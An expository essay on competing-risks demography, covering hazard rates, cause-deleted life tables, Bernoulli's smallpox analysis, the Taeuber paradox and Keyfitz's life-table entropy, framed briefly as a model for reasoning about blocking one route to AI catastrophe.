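# Competing risks and cause-deleted life tables as a model for blocking one route to AI catastrophe

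## Life tables, hazard rates and catastrophes with several causes

Competing risks are several possible causes of one terminal event, usually death, of which only the first to occur is observed. Demographers usually measure how much one cause matters by setting its death rate to zero, leaving the other rates unchanged, and calculating how much longer people would live. The result is a cause-deleted life table, and the gains in it tend to be surprisingly small. Cancer accounted for nearly 18 percent of US deaths in the 1970s, yet Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, found that deleting it would add only about 3 percent to the life expectancy of American men at 1964 death rates.

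A similar question arises about advanced AI. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in more than one way. People might lose control of AI systems, someone might use them to do enormous harm, or humans might gradually lose influence over events. How much would it help to block one of these while the others remain possible?

### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Very few people die at 103, because very few people live that long. But the hazard rate at that age is very high, since it is measured only among people who reach it.

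Write $\mu(a)$ for the hazard rate at age $a$. In a short stretch of time $da$, a fraction $\mu(a)\,da$ of the survivors dies, so the surviving share of the group shrinks in proportion to its own current size. Solving that relation gives the survival curve:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \mu(a)\,da\right)$$

The integral is the accumulated hazard from age 0 to age $t$. For a large group, $S(t)$ is the share still alive at $t$. For one person, it is a survival probability, the chance that the event does not happen between 0 and $t$.

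Life expectancy is the area under this curve, $e_0 = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt$. In each short interval $dt$, a share $S(t)$ of the original group is alive, which adds $S(t)\,dt$ to the average time lived per person. Summing over all intervals gives the integral.

The easiest case is a constant hazard rate, and Keyfitz starts from it too. The area under the curve is then $1/\mu$, so a hazard of 2 percent a year means an expected wait of $1/0.02 = 50$ years. The median wait is shorter, at about 35 years, because a long tail raises the average. About 37 percent of the group are still waiting at year 50 and about 14 percent at year 100. A constant hazard also implies no ageing, so someone who has already waited 30 years can still expect to wait another 50 on average.

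Human mortality follows a very different pattern. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) lists the number of survivors at each age. The average hazard rate calculated from these counts is about 0.01 percent a year between the ages of 5 and 10, about 6 percent between 80 and 85, and about 31 percent between 95 and 100.

### Life tables

A life table starts with an imagined group of newborns, by convention 100,000, and shows how many would survive to each age under fixed death rates, along with the life expectancy at that age. It has one row per year of age, and plotting the number of survivors against age gives the survival curve.

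The row for 20-year-old men in the 2024 US table shows how the columns are related. Out of 100,000 newborn boys, 98,783 reach their twentieth birthday. Their probability of dying before the twenty-first is 0.001028, which gives 102 deaths. The men who survive the year each live one person-year and those who die live about half of one, for a total of 98,732. Adding the person-years in all the rows below gives 5,668,761. Dividing that by the 98,783 men alive at 20 gives an average of 57.4 more years of life. This calculation again finds the area under the survival curve, by adding up strips one year wide.

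The rest of the table is calculated from the column of death probabilities, so demographers can explore "what if" questions by changing that column and recalculating life expectancy. For the US population as a whole, the 2024 rates give a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years and a 59.0 percent chance of reaching 80.

Life tables come in two kinds, though their columns look identical. A cohort table follows one real generation through life, such as everyone born in 1970. Nobody can complete it from recorded deaths until the whole generation has died, and Arias and colleagues point out that a table for the 1970 generation would need projections for the deaths still to come. A period table applies the death rates of a single year, at every age, to an imaginary group that lives its whole life under them. The figure of 79.0 years comes from a period table. A girl born in 2024 will meet the death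 rates of 2044 when she turns 20 and those of 2104 when she turns 80, so if medicine improves she can expect to live longer than the period table implies.

Period figures can also fluctuate from year to year in a way that a generation's average lifespan does not. US life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, and a fall in deaths from unintentional injury contributed most. The rise reflects death rates in those two calendar years more than the length of anyone's whole life. Keyfitz's 3 percent for cancer is also a period figure, since it describes hypothetical men who live their whole lives at 1964 death rates with cancer deaths removed.

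### Several causes, one death

So far the hazard rate has been a single number at each age, covering all causes of death. Dividing it by cause raises a difficulty, because a death from one cause rules out death from the others. Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* gives the example of elderly patients in a cancer ward, who might die of cancer, of a heart attack or in a traffic accident.

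Birnbaum (1979), in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, traces the problem to Daniel Bernoulli, who asked in the eighteenth century how the life tables of his day would change if mandatory vaccination ended smallpox deaths. Bernoulli had records of ages at death, but he also needed to know how long the people who died of smallpox would have lived without it, and he had no way to find out.

In Birnbaum's notation, each person has a list of potential lifetimes $X_1, X_2, \ldots, X_k$, one for each cause, where $X_j$ is the time at which cause $j$ would kill them. The actual lifetime is the shortest of these, $W = \min(X_1, \ldots, X_k)$. An observer learns $W$ and which cause it was, but never learns the other potential lifetimes.

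What observers can measure directly is a hazard rate for each cause: the rate at which people still alive die of that cause, with all the other causes at work around them. These rates add up. Each death has one cause on record, so the deaths in any short interval split into deaths from cause 1, deaths from cause 2 and so on, with nothing left over:

$$\mu(t) = \mu_1(t) + \mu_2(t) + \cdots + \mu_k(t)$$

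Because the hazards add inside an exponential, the survival curve is a product with one factor for each cause. Some probabilities of dying do not add across causes, so we need two definitions.

### Crude and net probability

The crude probability of death from a cause is the chance of dying from that cause while all the other causes are also at work. The net probability is the chance of dying from it if no other cause were at work. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) defines the net probability using an experimental animal in hypothetical conditions where it faces only one risk. No animal or person lives in those conditions, so the net probability, unlike the crude one, doesn't describe what actually happens and has to be calculated.

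Take the constant hazard of 2 percent a year again and split it between two causes, A with 1.5 percent and B with 0.5 percent. Suppose for now that they are independent, so that how soon A would strike tells one nothing about how soon B would. Over 50 years:

| | Hazard rate per year | Crude probability | Net probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 1.5% | 47.4% | 52.8% |
| Cause B | 0.5% | 15.8% | 22.1% |
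| Sum | 2.0% | 63.2% | 74.9% |

The chance of dying from either cause within 50 years is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63.2 percent. A has three quarters of the hazard throughout, so it causes three quarters of the deaths, and the crude probabilities add up to the right total. Each net probability assumes that its cause is the only one. B's is $1 - e^{-0.25}$, or 22.1 percent, higher than its crude probability because A no longer kills anyone first. The net probabilities add up to more than the true total because they count twice the 11.7 percent of people whom both causes would have struck within the 50 years. Cronin and Feuer's work on cancer mortality makes the same point in general terms, that crude probabilities divide observed mortality among its causes and net probabilities do not.

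The gap between the crude and net probabilities is widest over an unlimited time. The crude probabilities approach 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B. Both net probabilities approach 100 percent, because a cause with a constant hazard is certain to occur eventually if no other cause occurs first.

The formula for the crude probability explains the behaviour that most often misleads people. For cause $j$ up to time $t$ it is

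$$\int_0^t S(u)\,\mu_j(u)\,du$$

that is, the chance of still being alive at each moment, times the hazard from cause $j$ at that moment, summed over time. As Andersen and colleagues, in *Competing Risks as a Multi-State Model*, note, the survival term $S(u)$ depends on the hazards of all the causes. So the crude probability for B can change when nothing about B has changed. Raise A's hazard from 1.5 to 5 percent a year and B's crude probability over 50 years drops from 15.8 to about 8.5 percent, although B is exactly as dangerous as before. Lower A's hazard and the crude probability for B goes up.

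MEASURE Evaluation's *Construction of Multiple-Decrement Life Tables* calculates crude probabilities of death from the death rates of Costa Rican males in 1960. At those rates, of 100,000 newborn boys, 4,120 would eventually die of diarrhoea (more than half of them before the age of five), 17,070 of cancer, 27,645 of cardiovascular disease and 51,165 of everything else. The four numbers add up to 100,000, as crude figures over a whole lifetime must. But the 17 percent for cancer doesn't measure how dangerous cancer was by itself, because a boy who died of diarrhoea at two could not die of cancer at seventy.

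Birnbaum gives an artificial example in which the two kinds of probability differ even more. Doctors watch a group of patients for a fixed period to see who develops some condition, and some patients drop out. He chose the probabilities to make the calculation easy. If every patient stayed, all of them would develop the condition by the end of the period, so the net probability is 100 percent. The doctors would see the condition in only a third of the patients, because the other two thirds would drop out before developing it.

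Every net figure here assumes that the causes are independent. Under that assumption, the hazard rate measured for a cause while the others are present equals the rate it would have alone, so one can delete the other causes from the calculation without changing the remaining hazard rates. Birnbaum calls the assumption obviously unrealistic in many practical situations.

### Routes to an AI catastrophe

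The terminal event in this mathematics need not be a death. Engineers use the same mathematics for machines that stop as soon as any part fails. They can see which part failed first, but not how long the others would have lasted. According to Birnbaum, engineers want to know, among other things, how much longer the whole machine would run if they strengthened one component.

A route is one way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as loss of control, misuse or gradual loss of human influence. Blocking a route means setting the chance of catastrophe by that route to zero, which corresponds to deleting a cause of death from a life table.

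A human survival curve always falls to zero because everyone dies. An AI catastrophe may never happen, so its survival curve may level off above zero. If the hazard rate is 2 percent in the first year and shrinks by a tenth every year after that, the accumulated hazard never exceeds 0.2, and the survival curve levels off at $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82 percent. The expected time to catastrophe is then infinite, which makes it useless as a summary. A more useful measure is the survival probability, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period of risk or over a stated number of years.

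The hazard rates are harder to establish than the formulas that use them. Demographers estimate hazard rates from registered deaths, and engineers can run spare parts until they break. There are no comparable records for AI catastrophe, so any hazard rate for a route is somebody's judgement.

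## How a cause-deleted life table is built

Daniel Bernoulli asked how much longer people would live if nobody died of smallpox. He lacked the smallpox figures he needed to work this out, so he made assumptions. He wanted to encourage inoculation, an older method than vaccination, in which a doctor infected a healthy person with material from a smallpox pustule. The illness was usually mild and gave lifelong immunity, but it occasionally killed, so Bernoulli needed to judge whether the risk was worth taking. A colleague read his paper to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1760. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints most of it in English, with a modern commentary.

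### Bernoulli's calculation

Bernoulli started from a life table that the astronomer Edmund Halley had drawn up for the city of Breslau. It listed survivors by age but gave no causes of death. It began with 1,000 one-year-olds, so Bernoulli had to guess the number of births, which he put at 1,300.

To separate smallpox deaths from all others, Bernoulli assumed that people who had never had smallpox had a 1 in 8 chance of catching it each year, and that it killed 1 in 8 of those who caught it. He also assumed that both rates were the same at every age and that nobody caught smallpox twice.

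He then needed to know how many people at each age had not yet had the disease. Write $\ell$ for the number alive at age $x$ and $s$ for those among them who have never had smallpox. Let $1/n$ be the yearly risk of catching it and $1/m$ the risk of dying once infected. In a short time $dx$, infection removes $s\,dx/n$ people from the group $s$. Other diseases remove some too. Deaths from other diseases are all deaths, $-d\ell$, minus the smallpox deaths, $s\,dx/(mn)$, and the group's proportional share of them is $s/\ell$. So

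$$-ds = \frac{s}{n}\,dx + \frac{s}{\ell}\left(-d\ell - \frac{s}{mn}\,dx\right)$$

which has the solution

$$s = \frac{m\,\ell}{(m-1)e^{x/n}+1}$$

With $m = n = 8$, the formula implies that 896 of the 1,000 one-year-olds had not yet had smallpox. On average, about 1,098 children were uninfected during the first year, so about 137 caught the disease and 17 died of it. Since 300 children died that year, the other 283 died of something else. Bernoulli repeated this for every year up to 24, by which age smallpox had killed about 98 of the 1,300, or roughly one in thirteen, close to the share in the mortality lists of the time.

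Next he rebuilt the table without the smallpox deaths. The 17 children saved in the first year would bring the number of one-year-olds to 1,017. In the original table, other diseases killed 133 of every 1,000 children between their first and second birthdays. The same proportion of 1,017 is about 135, which leaves 882 two-year-olds. Continuing in this way, Bernoulli found that 644 of the 1,300 children, instead of 565, would reach age 25, and that life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. He also allowed for deaths from inoculation itself. Even if it killed one child in every 200, life expectancy would still be 29 years 7 months.

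The gain is about 12 percent, although smallpox caused less than 8 percent of deaths. More than half of its victims in Bernoulli's table died before they were five, so each of them lost many years of life. Cancer accounts for nearly 18 percent of deaths, but the gain from removing it is only 3 percent because each victim loses fewer years.

Bernoulli's assumptions about infection were rough. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) used old records from Verona and The Hague to estimate how the risks varied with age. The chance of catching smallpox peaked around age seven, and the disease was least deadly around age 15.

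Bernoulli made another assumption that has lasted much longer, that people saved from smallpox would die of other diseases at the same rate as everyone else their age. He wrote that deaths from other diseases were "undoubtedly proportional to the number who live to this age". Dietz and Heesterbeek call this independence the key assumption of his model and think it needs modification.

### From smallpox to any cause of death

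The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked Bernoulli's paper within months. According to *Multiple decrements or competing risks* (Seal, 1977), d'Alembert argued that comparing life expectancies was the wrong way to decide about inoculation, because it weighed an immediate danger against a distant one.

He missed a better method as a result. D'Alembert had found a way to delete a cause of death without modelling how people catch it. Divide the deaths from the cause at each age by the number of people alive at that age, which gives the hazard rate for the cause, $\mu_c(a)$. The survival curve without the cause is then

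$$S_{-c}(x) = S(x)\,\exp\left(\int_0^x \mu_c(a)\,da\right)$$

The survival curve $S(x)$ contains a factor for each cause, and multiplying by this exponential cancels the factor for cause $c$. Dietz and Heesterbeek point out that the method works for any cause of death, whereas Bernoulli's works only for infections that leave survivors immune. But this general method needs records of deaths by age and cause, which Bernoulli did not have.

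*Smallpox and the double decrement table* (1979) credits Bernoulli with the first life table in which people leave the group in two different ways, but adds that actuaries never took it as their starting point. Seal found that the formula for survival as a product of one factor per cause first appeared in a book by Antoine Cournot in 1843. The English actuary William Makeham seems to have discovered it independently in 1867, and in the 1870s he used it to reinterpret the smallpox calculations. Makeham thought of the death rate as a sum of "partial forces of mortality", his phrase in the obituary *The late William Matthew Makeham*. Any cause can therefore be deleted by dropping its partial force from the sum and recalculating survival from the rest.

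The formula requires a hazard rate at every moment of life, but statistical offices count deaths over whole age intervals, such as 60 to 65. In 1961 the biostatistician Chin Long Chiang got around this by assuming that each cause makes up a constant share of the hazard within an interval. The assumption is now named after him, although Seal traces it back to work by Greville in the late 1940s and Meier in 1940.

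### The modern method

With Chiang's assumption, anyone who has an ordinary life table and a count of deaths by cause can build a cause-deleted one:

1. For each age interval, find the survival probability $p$ and the share $R$ of deaths that are due to the cause.
2. Replace $p$ with $p^{\,1-R}$.
3. Start again with 100,000 births and multiply by the new probabilities one after another. This gives the new column of survivors.
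4. Add up the years lived in all the intervals and divide by 100,000 to get the new life expectancy.

The exponent follows from the fact that hazard rates add. With $\mu(a)$ as the total hazard rate, the probability of surviving the interval is

$$p = \exp\left(-\int \mu(a)\,da\right)$$

with the integral running from the start of the interval to its end. If the cause makes up a constant fraction $R$ of the hazard, it also makes up a fraction $R$ of the deaths, so the death counts are enough to find $R$. Deleting the cause leaves a hazard rate of $(1-R)\,\mu(a)$, and the new survival probability is

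$$p^* = \exp\left(-(1-R)\int \mu(a)\,da\right) = p^{\,1-R}$$

Keyfitz uses the same property when he changes death rates from all causes at once. Multiplying the hazard rate by a constant raises the survival curve to the power of that constant.

Simply subtracting the deaths from a cause overstates how many people would survive without it. Suppose 100 people are alive at 60, half of them die before 80, and the cause is responsible for a quarter of those deaths. Subtracting its 12.5 deaths would leave 62.5 survivors instead of 50. The formula gives a survival rate of $0.5^{0.75}$, or about 59.5 percent. The difference is about three people who would avoid dying of the cause but die of something else before 80.

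The same example shows how much the assumption of a constant share matters. If all the deaths from the cause came at the very end of the interval, the people saved would have no time to die of anything else, and 62.5 percent would be correct. If they all came at the very beginning, 87.5 people would face the other causes and 50 would survive them, a survival probability of 57.1 percent. So over 20 years the true answer could be anywhere from 57.1 to 62.5 percent, depending on when those deaths occur. The assumption makes almost no difference over short intervals. Over a single year with a 2 percent risk of death, and again a quarter of the deaths due to the cause, the two extremes are 98.49 and 98.50 percent.

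Bernoulli's table has this small error because he subtracted the smallpox deaths. It shows 1,017 children reaching age one if smallpox were removed. His exact solution gives 1,015, as does the modern formula with $p = 1000/1300$ and $R = 17.1/300$. Bernoulli knew that his year-by-year method was an approximation and checked it at two later ages. At 16, for example, the table gives 700.1 survivors and the exact solution gives 697.4.

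Shorter intervals don't help with the other assumption, that the causes are independent. The formula relies on independence to keep the remaining hazard at $(1-R)\,\mu(a)$ after the cause is removed.

### A worked example

A table with three age intervals can illustrate the whole method. Suppose 85 percent of newborns reach 60, half of those reach 80, and nobody lives past 100. One cause accounts for 30 percent of deaths before 60, 25 percent between 60 and 80, and 15 percent after 80.

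| Ages | Survival probability | Share of deaths due to the cause | Deaths from the cause per 100,000 births | Survival probability without the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.85 | 30% | 4,500 | 0.8925 |
| 60–80 | 0.50 | 25% | 10,625 | 0.5946 |
| 80–100 | 0 | 15% | 6,375 | 0 |

The new probabilities are $0.85^{0.7}$ and $0.5^{0.75}$. Multiplying the 100,000 births by the first, and the result by the second, gives the new numbers of survivors. To count the years lived, we assume the number alive falls in a straight line over each interval. Before the deletion, the average number alive between birth and 60 is halfway between 100,000 and 85,000, or 92,500. Over 60 years that comes to 5.55 million person-years, or 55.5 years for each newborn.

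| Ages | Survivors at the end, with the cause | Survivors at the end, without it | Years lived per newborn, with the cause | Years lived per newborn, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 85,000 | 89,247 | 55.50 | 56.77 |
| 60–80 | 42,500 | 53,067 | 12.75 | 14.23 |
| 80–100 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 5.31 |
| Total | | | 72.50 | 76.31 |

Deleting the cause raises life expectancy from 72.5 to 76.3 years. This is a gain of only about 5 percent, although the cause was responsible for 21.5 percent of the deaths (21,500 of 100,000).

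The table simplifies the last interval. Its survival probability is zero with or without the cause, and the extra years in that row come only from the larger number of people who reach 80. In reality those people would also die a little later, because removing the cause lowers their hazard by 15 percent. Including that effect would bring life expectancy to about 76.7 years.

### Why gains do not add

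Call the deleted cause A, and suppose that a second cause, B, is responsible for 40 percent of the deaths before 60 and 50 percent of those between 60 and 80. The same calculation, with the last interval treated as before, gives:

| Causes deleted | Survivors to age 80 | Life expectancy | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42,500 | 72.5 | |
| A | 53,067 | 76.3 | 3.8 |
| B | 64,141 | 79.1 | 6.6 |
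| A and B | 80,088 | 84.1 | 11.6 |

The separate gains add up to 10.4 years, but deleting both causes adds 11.6. The number of survivors to age 80 shows why. Deleting A adds 10,567 survivors and deleting B adds 21,641, a total of 32,208, but deleting both adds 37,588. The other 5,380 are people whom A and B would each have killed before 80 if the other had not, and whom nothing else would have killed by then. Deleting only one cause doesn't get them to 80, because they die of the other.

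The algebra is short. Let $S_A(t)$ and $S_B(t)$ be the factors that A and B contribute to the survival curve $S(t)$. Deleting A divides the curve by $S_A$, deleting B divides it by $S_B$, and deleting both divides it by the product. The joint gain minus the two separate gains is then

$$\int_0^\infty S(t)\left(\frac{1}{S_A(t)}-1\right)\left(\frac{1}{S_B(t)}-1\right)dt$$

Neither bracket can be negative, because $S_A$ and $S_B$ never exceed 1. So when causes are independent, deleting two together adds at least the sum of the separate gains, and more whenever some people would have died of either.

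If the hazard rates are constant at 1.5 percent a year for A and 0.5 percent for B, and there are no other causes of death, life expectancy is 50 years. Deleting B raises it to 66.7 years, deleting A raises it to 200, and deleting both makes it infinite because no cause of death remains.

The number of years gained by deleting a cause therefore depends on which other causes remain. In the three-interval table, deleting A adds 3.8 years if B is still present and 5.0 years if B has already been deleted. In Keyfitz's example, deleting each kind of cancer separately and adding up the gains gives a different total from deleting them all at once. Anyone who compares causes by their gains has to say which other causes are still present and how broadly each cause is defined.

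### Counterfactuals and forecasts

Calazans and Queiroz (2020), in *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, deleted eight groups of causes, one at a time, from life tables for ten Latin American countries. They counted only the years lived between ages 15 and 60, a maximum of 45 per person. In Brazil and Colombia, deleting external causes, which include violence and accidents, would add about seven times as many years for men as for women. We can learn a good deal from this about who dies of those causes, but not whether any government could prevent the deaths. Calazans and Queiroz call such results "a counterfactual exercise and not an epidemiological forecast", though they think the exercise can help with planning.

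A forecast would have to deal with timing as well. The standard calculation removes a cause completely and from the first day, while real cures arrive late or not at all. Naik and Adamic (2020), in *Life expectancy improvement for multiple cure distributions*, replace this all-or-nothing choice with a probability $F(t)$ that a cure exists by time $t$. If $h(t)$ is the total hazard rate and $h_j(t)$ the hazard rate for cause $j$, the new hazard rate is

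$$h^*(t) = h(t) - F(t)\,h_j(t)$$

Setting $F(t)$ to 1 from the start gives the ordinary cause-deleted table, and setting it to 0 leaves the original one.

With the constant hazards used earlier, deleting B immediately adds 16.7 years to a life expectancy of 50. If the cure for B is certain to arrive but takes 20 years, the gain falls to 11.2 years, because about a third of the group has died by then. If the cure has only an even chance of ever arriving, the expected gain is smaller still.

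Naik and Adamic also write that calculating directly from hazard rates does not assume that causes are independent. That is true of the subtraction, but interpreting the result as the life expectancy people would have without the cause still requires assuming independence.

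## Why removing cancer adds only a few years

In the United States of the 1970s, a cure for cancer would have prevented about 350,000 deaths in its first year and lowered the death rate by nearly 18 percent. But the people it saved would eventually die of something else, so there might later be as many deaths each year as before, and the cure would only have given people "the opportunity to die of heart disease". The cure therefore seems to reduce deaths by either nearly 18 percent or nothing, depending on whether they are counted in the first year or in the long run. Keyfitz named this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

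Eliminating cancer would at first reduce deaths by 18 percent. Keyfitz imagined a cure that prevented the roughly 30,000 cancer deaths expected in the coming month. If the people saved were otherwise in average health for their age, with a death rate of about 1 percent a year, only about 24 of them would die of something else within the month. But over the following decades, many of them would reach the ages at which heart disease is common, and deaths from other causes would rise.

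After a cure, the number of deaths per year eventually returns to its old level if the number of births stays the same. Suppose a country has a million births a year and a life expectancy of 70. Its population settles at 70 million, with a million deaths a year. If a cure raises life expectancy by 3 percent, the population eventually grows to 72.1 million, but a million people still die each year, because everyone born still dies once. The death rate falls by about 3 percent, from 14.3 to 13.9 per thousand, only because more people are alive.

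So in the long run the benefit of a cure is the extra years people live, and Keyfitz resolved the paradox by asking how many years that is. The number depends on how long, on average, the people saved live before another cause kills them. Road accidents and infectious diseases kill people young, so preventing those deaths adds many years. Cancer victims are much older, only about ten years younger than heart disease victims. Someone saved from cancer at 75 will soon reach ages at which the hazard rate from all other causes is high.

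### How many years a cure would add

Keyfitz calculated the gain from deleting cancer for American men at 1964 death rates. Anderson (1999), in *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death*, did the same for the whole US population around 1990, and *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) repeated the calculation for a decade later. Watanabe, Omori and colleagues (2007) give figures for Japan in *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, estimates the gain for Germany and cites an estimate for the Netherlands.

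| Population | Cause deleted | Years added to life expectancy at birth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US men, 1964 | Cancer | 2.265 | Keyfitz |
| US, 1989–91 | Cancer | 3.36 | Anderson |
| US, 1989–91 | Major cardiovascular diseases | 6.73 | Anderson |
| US, 1999–2001 | Cancer | More than 3 | *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* |
| US, 1999–2001 | Heart disease | Almost 4 | *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* |
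| Japan, 1965 | Cancer | 2.02 (men), 1.98 (women) | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Japan, 1995 | Cancer | 3.84 (men), 2.76 (women) | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 2009 | Cancer | 4.1 (men), 3.6 (women) | Gandjour |
| Germany, 2014 | Cancer | 3.25 | Gandjour |

All the cancer figures are between about 2 and 4 years. The two American figures for the heart and circulation are not comparable, because major cardiovascular diseases also include strokes.

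The newest estimate, by Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death*, is a worldwide gain of 1.16 years. It uses 2022 data on 185 countries, far more than the other estimates cover. The gain is smaller than in the other estimates largely because Sun, Liang and colleagues removed only cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69, about half of all cancer deaths.

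### Why the gain can grow when cancer stays the same

For Japanese men, the life expectancy gained by deleting cancer nearly doubled in thirty years. Very little of that increase came from cancer becoming deadlier.

Watanabe and colleagues divided the rise in Japanese life expectancy among causes of death. Men's life expectancy rose by 8.58 years between 1965 and 1995. Changes in cancer mortality lowered it by 0.05 years, because fewer men died of stomach cancer but more died of cancers of the lung, liver and intestine.

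The difference between life expectancy without cancer and actual life expectancy grew by 1.82 years, from 2.02 to 3.84, mostly because other causes of death declined. Actual life expectancy rose by 8.58 years, so life expectancy without cancer must have risen by 8.58 + 1.82 = 10.40 years. Only the other causes can affect life expectancy without cancer, so their decline produced all of that rise. It also added 8.63 years to actual life expectancy (the 8.58 years plus the 0.05 lost to cancer), so it widened the difference by 10.40 − 8.63 = 1.77 years.

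Falling mortality from other causes therefore accounts for about 97 percent of the increase. This percentage is rough, because the method for dividing life expectancy among causes is approximate and the calculation assumes that causes are independent. But the explanation makes sense, because strokes and other diseases of the brain's blood vessels were Japan's leading cause of death until 1981, and mortality from them fell greatly. A man saved from cancer in 1965 was therefore much more likely to die of a stroke soon afterwards than a man saved in 1995.

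Among Japanese women, cancer mortality fell enough to add 0.57 years to life expectancy. By itself, this would have reduced the gain from deleting the remaining cancer deaths. But the gain rose by 0.78 years, so the decline in other causes must have raised it by about 1.35 years.

Rich and poor countries differ in a similar way. Sun and colleagues grouped countries by the human development index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. The age-adjusted death rate from cancer between ages 30 and 69 is nearly the same in the most developed countries (135 per 100,000 a year) as in the least developed (129). But removing those deaths would add 1.44 years to life expectancy in the most developed countries and only 0.76 in the least developed. Cancer causes 29 percent of deaths at those ages in the first group and 10 percent in the second, because so many people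 in poor countries die of other causes. Sun and colleagues think competing risks explain part of the difference. They also mention differences in detection and diagnosis, and warn that weaker records in poorer countries may distort the comparison.

### The effect of a one percent improvement

Medicine rarely eliminates a disease completely, so Keyfitz thought it would be more useful to know what happens if deaths from a cause fall by 1 percent. Dividing the gain from a complete cure by 100 gives the wrong answer, because the gain is not proportional to the reduction. He derived a measure for small changes, now called life-table entropy and written $H$. It is the percentage rise in life expectancy when death rates at all ages fall by 1 percent.

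To derive it, multiply the hazard rate at every age by $1+\delta$, where $\delta = -0.01$ means a 1 percent fall. The survival curve $S(a)$ becomes $S(a)^{1+\delta}$, and the new life expectancy is

$$e_0^* = \int_0^\infty S(a)^{1+\delta}\,da$$

For small $\delta$, the first two terms of a Taylor series give a good approximation:

$$S(a)^{1+\delta} \approx S(a) + \delta\,S(a)\ln S(a)$$

Integrating both terms and dividing by the old life expectancy gives

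$$\frac{e_0^*}{e_0} \approx 1 - \delta H, \qquad H = \frac{-\int_0^\infty S(a)\ln S(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty S(a)\,da}$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the minus sign makes $H$ positive. The name "entropy" comes from the numerator, which has the same form as Claude Shannon's measure of information.

Three simple survival curves give a sense of scale:

- **Constant hazard.** Here $S(a) = e^{-\mu a}$ and $-\ln S(a) = \mu a$. The numerator and the denominator both equal $1/\mu$, so $H = 1$. Reducing the hazard by 1 percent raises life expectancy by 1 percent.
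- **Straight line.** If survivors decline steadily from birth to a maximum age $\omega$, the numerator is $\omega/4$ and the denominator $\omega/2$, so $H = 0.5$.
- **Everyone dies at 75.** $S(a)$ is 1 until the age of 75, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so $H = 0$. There are no earlier deaths to prevent.

For the United States in 1964, Keyfitz found $H$ to be 0.207 for men and 0.157 for women. If life expectancy is 70 years, a value of 0.207 means that cutting all death rates by 1 percent adds only about 53 days. A low $H$ also helps explain why, in countries with low mortality, women's life expectancy was only about 10 percent higher than men's even though men's death rates were around 50 percent higher.

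Rewriting the numerator shows why $H$ is so small for people. Let $e(x)$ be the remaining life expectancy at age $x$. Replacing $-\ln S(a)$ with the accumulated hazard and changing the order of integration gives

$$H e_0 = \int_0^\infty S(x)\,\mu(x)\,e(x)\,dx$$

The product $S(x)\,\mu(x)\,dx$ is the share of newborns who die around age $x$, and $e(x)$ is how many more years they could have expected to live had they survived. So $H e_0$ is the average number of years lost per death. Under a constant hazard, remaining life expectancy is the same at every age, so everyone who dies loses a full life expectancy. For American men in 1964, the average loss was about a fifth of life expectancy at birth.

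The same calculation works for a single cause. Replacing $\mu(x)$ with $\mu_c(x)$, the hazard rate for cause $c$, gives $H_c e_0$. The hazard rates for separate causes add up to the total, so the values of $H_c$ add up to $H$, although the gains from complete deletion are not additive. For American men in 1964, $H_c$ was 0.0302 for cancer and 0.0840 for cardiovascular and renal disease, or about 15 and 41 percent of $H$. Preventing 1 percent of cancer deaths would therefore raise men's life expectancy by about 0.03 percent.

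Multiplying the gain from a 1 percent improvement by 100 gives about 3 percent, the same as Keyfitz's figure for removing cancer completely. He called the agreement a coincidence and noted that it fails for heart disease. When only a few deaths from a cause are prevented, the people rescued may still die of the same cause later. A complete cure also prevents those later deaths, so it adds more than 100 times as much as a 1 percent improvement.

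With the constant hazards used earlier, 1.5 percent a year for A and 0.5 percent for B, life expectancy is 50 years and $H_c$ is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Multiplying the effect of a 1 percent reduction in a hazard by 100 underestimates the gain from deleting it. For B the estimate is 12.5 years and the true gain is 16.7. For A the estimate is 37.5 years and the true gain is 150.

Keyfitz also calculated these values for people who had reached 60, since 85 to 90 percent of babies in rich countries lived that long. For American men of 60, a 1 percent fall in all death rates would raise remaining life expectancy by 0.69 percent. A 1 percent fall in cancer deaths alone would raise it by 0.12 percent, and the same fall in deaths from cardiovascular and renal disease would raise it by 0.35 percent. These percentages are higher than at birth mainly because the gain is measured against fewer remaining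 years.

### Choosing between research projects

Suppose that two medical research projects cost the same. One would prevent a fraction $D_i$ of the deaths from cause $i$, and the other a fraction $D_j$ of the deaths from cause $j$. If the aim is to raise life expectancy, Keyfitz's rule is to choose the project on cause $i$ when

$$H_i D_i > H_j D_j$$

Which of two health projects raises life expectancy more can depend on whose death rates one uses. At the 1964 rates for American men, preventing 5 percent of cancer deaths would raise life expectancy by 0.151 percent, while preventing 2 percent of deaths from cardiovascular and renal disease would raise it by 0.168 percent. For women, the cancer project would raise it more, by 0.154 percent compared with 0.130 percent.

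The rule is reliable only for small reductions, because $H_c$ underestimates the effect of large ones. It also measures only length of life, so it omits the great suffering that Keyfitz mentions a cure for cancer would spare patients and the many hospital beds it would free. The beds might soon be needed again, because people would require care during their extra years. Gandjour calculated that in Germany this care would cost more than the savings on cancer care, so eliminating cancer would slightly raise lifetime health spending, by about €10,000 per person, excluding the cost of the drugs.

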